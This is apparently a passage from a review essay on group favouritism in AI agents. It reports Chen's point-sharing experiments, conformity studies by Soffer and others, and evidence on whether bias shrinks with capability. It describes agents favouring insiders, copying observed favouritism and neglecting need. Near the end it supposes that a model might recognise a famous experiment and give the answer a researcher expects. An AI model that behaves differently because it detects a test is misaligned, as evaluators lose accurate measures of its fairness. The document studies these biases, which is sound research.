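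Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points between two candidates, one from each group. In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, and in another it could keep some for itself. For some decisions the agent saw only the labels, while for others it also saw the record of the ten rounds. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, so the maximum is 10.

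Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 societies. The table shows how much favouritism the labels produced on their own and how much the record added.

| Model | Labels, free giving | Labels, costly giving | Record, free giving | Record, costly giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
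| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents lost nothing by giving, a group label alone was often enough to make them give nearly everything to the insider. When they had to give up something of their own, the label's effect shrank in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been large, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. Chen notes that agents lost nothing by giving in all the earlier experiments of this kind with language models, so those experiments probably overestimated how much a label matters.

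The free version is also closer to Tajfel's experiments, whose critics suspected that the boys used the labels because they had little else to base their decisions on. The evidence for this explanation is better in models. The free prompt included the sentence "you receive nothing either way". When Chen deleted it, the share of decisions that gave everything to one candidate fell from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points reduced the share to zero.

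In the costly version, most of the favouritism came from the record. The favouritism grew as an agent saw more rounds, and it extended to newcomers who had a group label but had never played. But rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the record's effect in some smaller models, including GPT-4.1 mini. Chen therefore limits the strong version of this claim to nine of the more capable OpenAI models.

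### Copying what the group does

A record could matter because agents become attached to their group, or because they copy what they have seen. Chen separated these explanations by writing the ten rounds in advance. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points equally, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other one. In the last, each group favoured itself, but this particular insider had been stingy to the agent and this particular outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version after each script. Negative numbers mean the outsider got more.

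| Model | Each group favours itself | Equal splits | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All the models favoured outsiders after watching their own group do so. An agent with a built-in loyalty to its group shouldn't do this, nor should one that is only repeating what it has read about Tajfel's experiments. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they observed and using the label to decide which strangers to treat that way.

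Live play can mislead about how fair a model is. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, but every agent in those societies was a copy of Astra, and since they all began with equal splits, they saw only equal splits. After a script in which each group favoured itself, Astra gave the insider 5.61 points more than the outsider. The gap was 4.96 points when Astra saw only others' past favouritism and 0.23 when it saw only its own. Astra might well favour its own group if it joined a society of less even-handed agents.

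Claude Opus 5.5 also split the points equally in live play. It barely copied favouritism towards its own group (0.83), but it copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily. This is closer to a real tendency to avoid favouring insiders, though an impartial model would have kept the split equal after the third script too.

When Chen added five rounds in which outsiders excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group, favouritism rose in some models and fell in others, with no general trend. Betrayal by two members of the agent's own group had a clearer effect. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents then gave much less even to insiders who had taken no part, and mostly kept the points rather than giving them to outsiders.

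A shared history could also lead models to give less weight to need. In societies with rich and poor groups, 11 of the 15 models gave a poorer stranger one or two points more than a richer one when there was no record of earlier rounds. With a record, the recipients' wealth made no real difference in most models. An aid system that keeps a long record of who has cooperated could also give too little weight to need.

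The points in Chen's game are worth nothing to a model, so even the version in which agents give up points involves no real sacrifice. The agents apparently treated the points as valuable, since they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points when they had no record to follow. It is unknown whether they would treat real budgets or computing time the same way.

### AI and human peers

The most worrying group boundary would be between AI and people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents divide points between members of two groups. The agents favoured their own group when both groups were AI, but not when they learned that everyone in the other group was human. The agents kept no points for themselves, so Chen's doubts about giving that requires no sacrifice also apply to the favouritism among AIs.

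Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether models' acceptance of an answer depends on who gives it. Twelve open models answered questions that each had one correct answer, after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels, and 17.4% of the time when the prompt described the participants as AI assistants like the model. When the prompt described them as humans, the rate was 11.8%, which did not differ significantly from the unlabelled case.

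Meaningless labels had a larger effect. The models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it came from their own colour group, but only 4.2% of the time when it came from the other. In the human experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, the corresponding figures were 58% and 8%, and 32% when there were no groups. So the models conformed less than people did, but their answers still depended on which group the majority belonged to.

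Adding one dissenter who gave the right answer sometimes made the models more likely to follow a wrong majority. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter to the other, the models followed the majority 21.4% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of groups, compared with 16.7% without a dissenter.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents detailed characters and found that the agents accepted wrong answers more often from agents with similar characters. Removing the character descriptions largely eliminated the difference, and telling the agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced it.

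Both experiments measure whose judgement a model relies on, not how much weight it gives to anyone's welfare. A person can trust a doctor more than a patient and still care more about the patient. But if AI systems that advise each other discount what outsiders tell them, they may overlook those people's needs even without giving their welfare less weight.

### Whether bias falls with capability

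If narrow concern came only from limited intelligence, more capable models should show less of it. Some results fit this prediction. In Chen's last script, 11 of the more capable OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider over the stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning step by step cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% when there were no groups, and removed most of the difference between insiders and outsiders. Mazeika has said that exchange rates between lives move much closer to one when models reason before choosing.

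Other results point the opposite way. In Chen's costly version, the record of past rounds increased favouritism more in GPT-5.6 Terra than in GPT-4.1 mini, perhaps because a more capable model is better at working out what its group has been doing. Raiyan found no identifiable victim effect in GPT-OSS-20B but a very large one in the larger GPT-OSS-120B, though this comparison is weak because the effect in GPT-OSS-120B reversed with temperature. Outside moral questions, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether irrelevant context changes models' choices between products. The two largest of four Qwen models were less affected than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest.

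AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* reports that more capable models, as measured by the broad knowledge test MMLU, had more structured preferences. But structured preferences can still be unfair, as they would be in a model that always ranked Nigerians above Americans.

Larger models can also make moral judgments more like people's without becoming more impartial. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 model versions thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to kill. The characters differed in age, sex, social status, fitness, species and number, among other things. Takemoto measured how far each model's preferences were from the average of millions of human decisions. This distance was typically about 21% smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable values that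 training sets). But a model that matched the human average perfectly would also share any tendency to value the young over the old or the rich over the poor.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of capability. As Takemoto notes, larger models usually also have more computing power, newer designs and different training. Takemoto controlled for model family and release date, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so gradual changes in training would be hard to detect. Companies don't publish the sizes of many leading models, so some sizes were estimates, and most companies keep their training data secret.

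Training can also affect test results directly. A model trained to treat nationalities equally would look impartial in a test about nationality, however intelligent it was. A model may also recognise a famous experiment. Most of the models Raiyan tested could explain the identifiable victim effect, and some of the prompts used the original text about Rokia almost word for word. GPT-5.2's tendency to give more to statistical victims might come from better reasoning, from training against bias, or from recognising which answer a researcher would consider biased.

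To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same instruction tuning, then repeat this with a different kind of tuning. Takemoto considers such controlled experiments impractical at the scale of today's models. For now, the best clue comes from comparing two highly capable models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved identically in live play, but after watching each group favour itself, Astra favoured insiders nearly seven times as much as Opus did. A difference that large probably has more to do with how OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models than with how capable they are.
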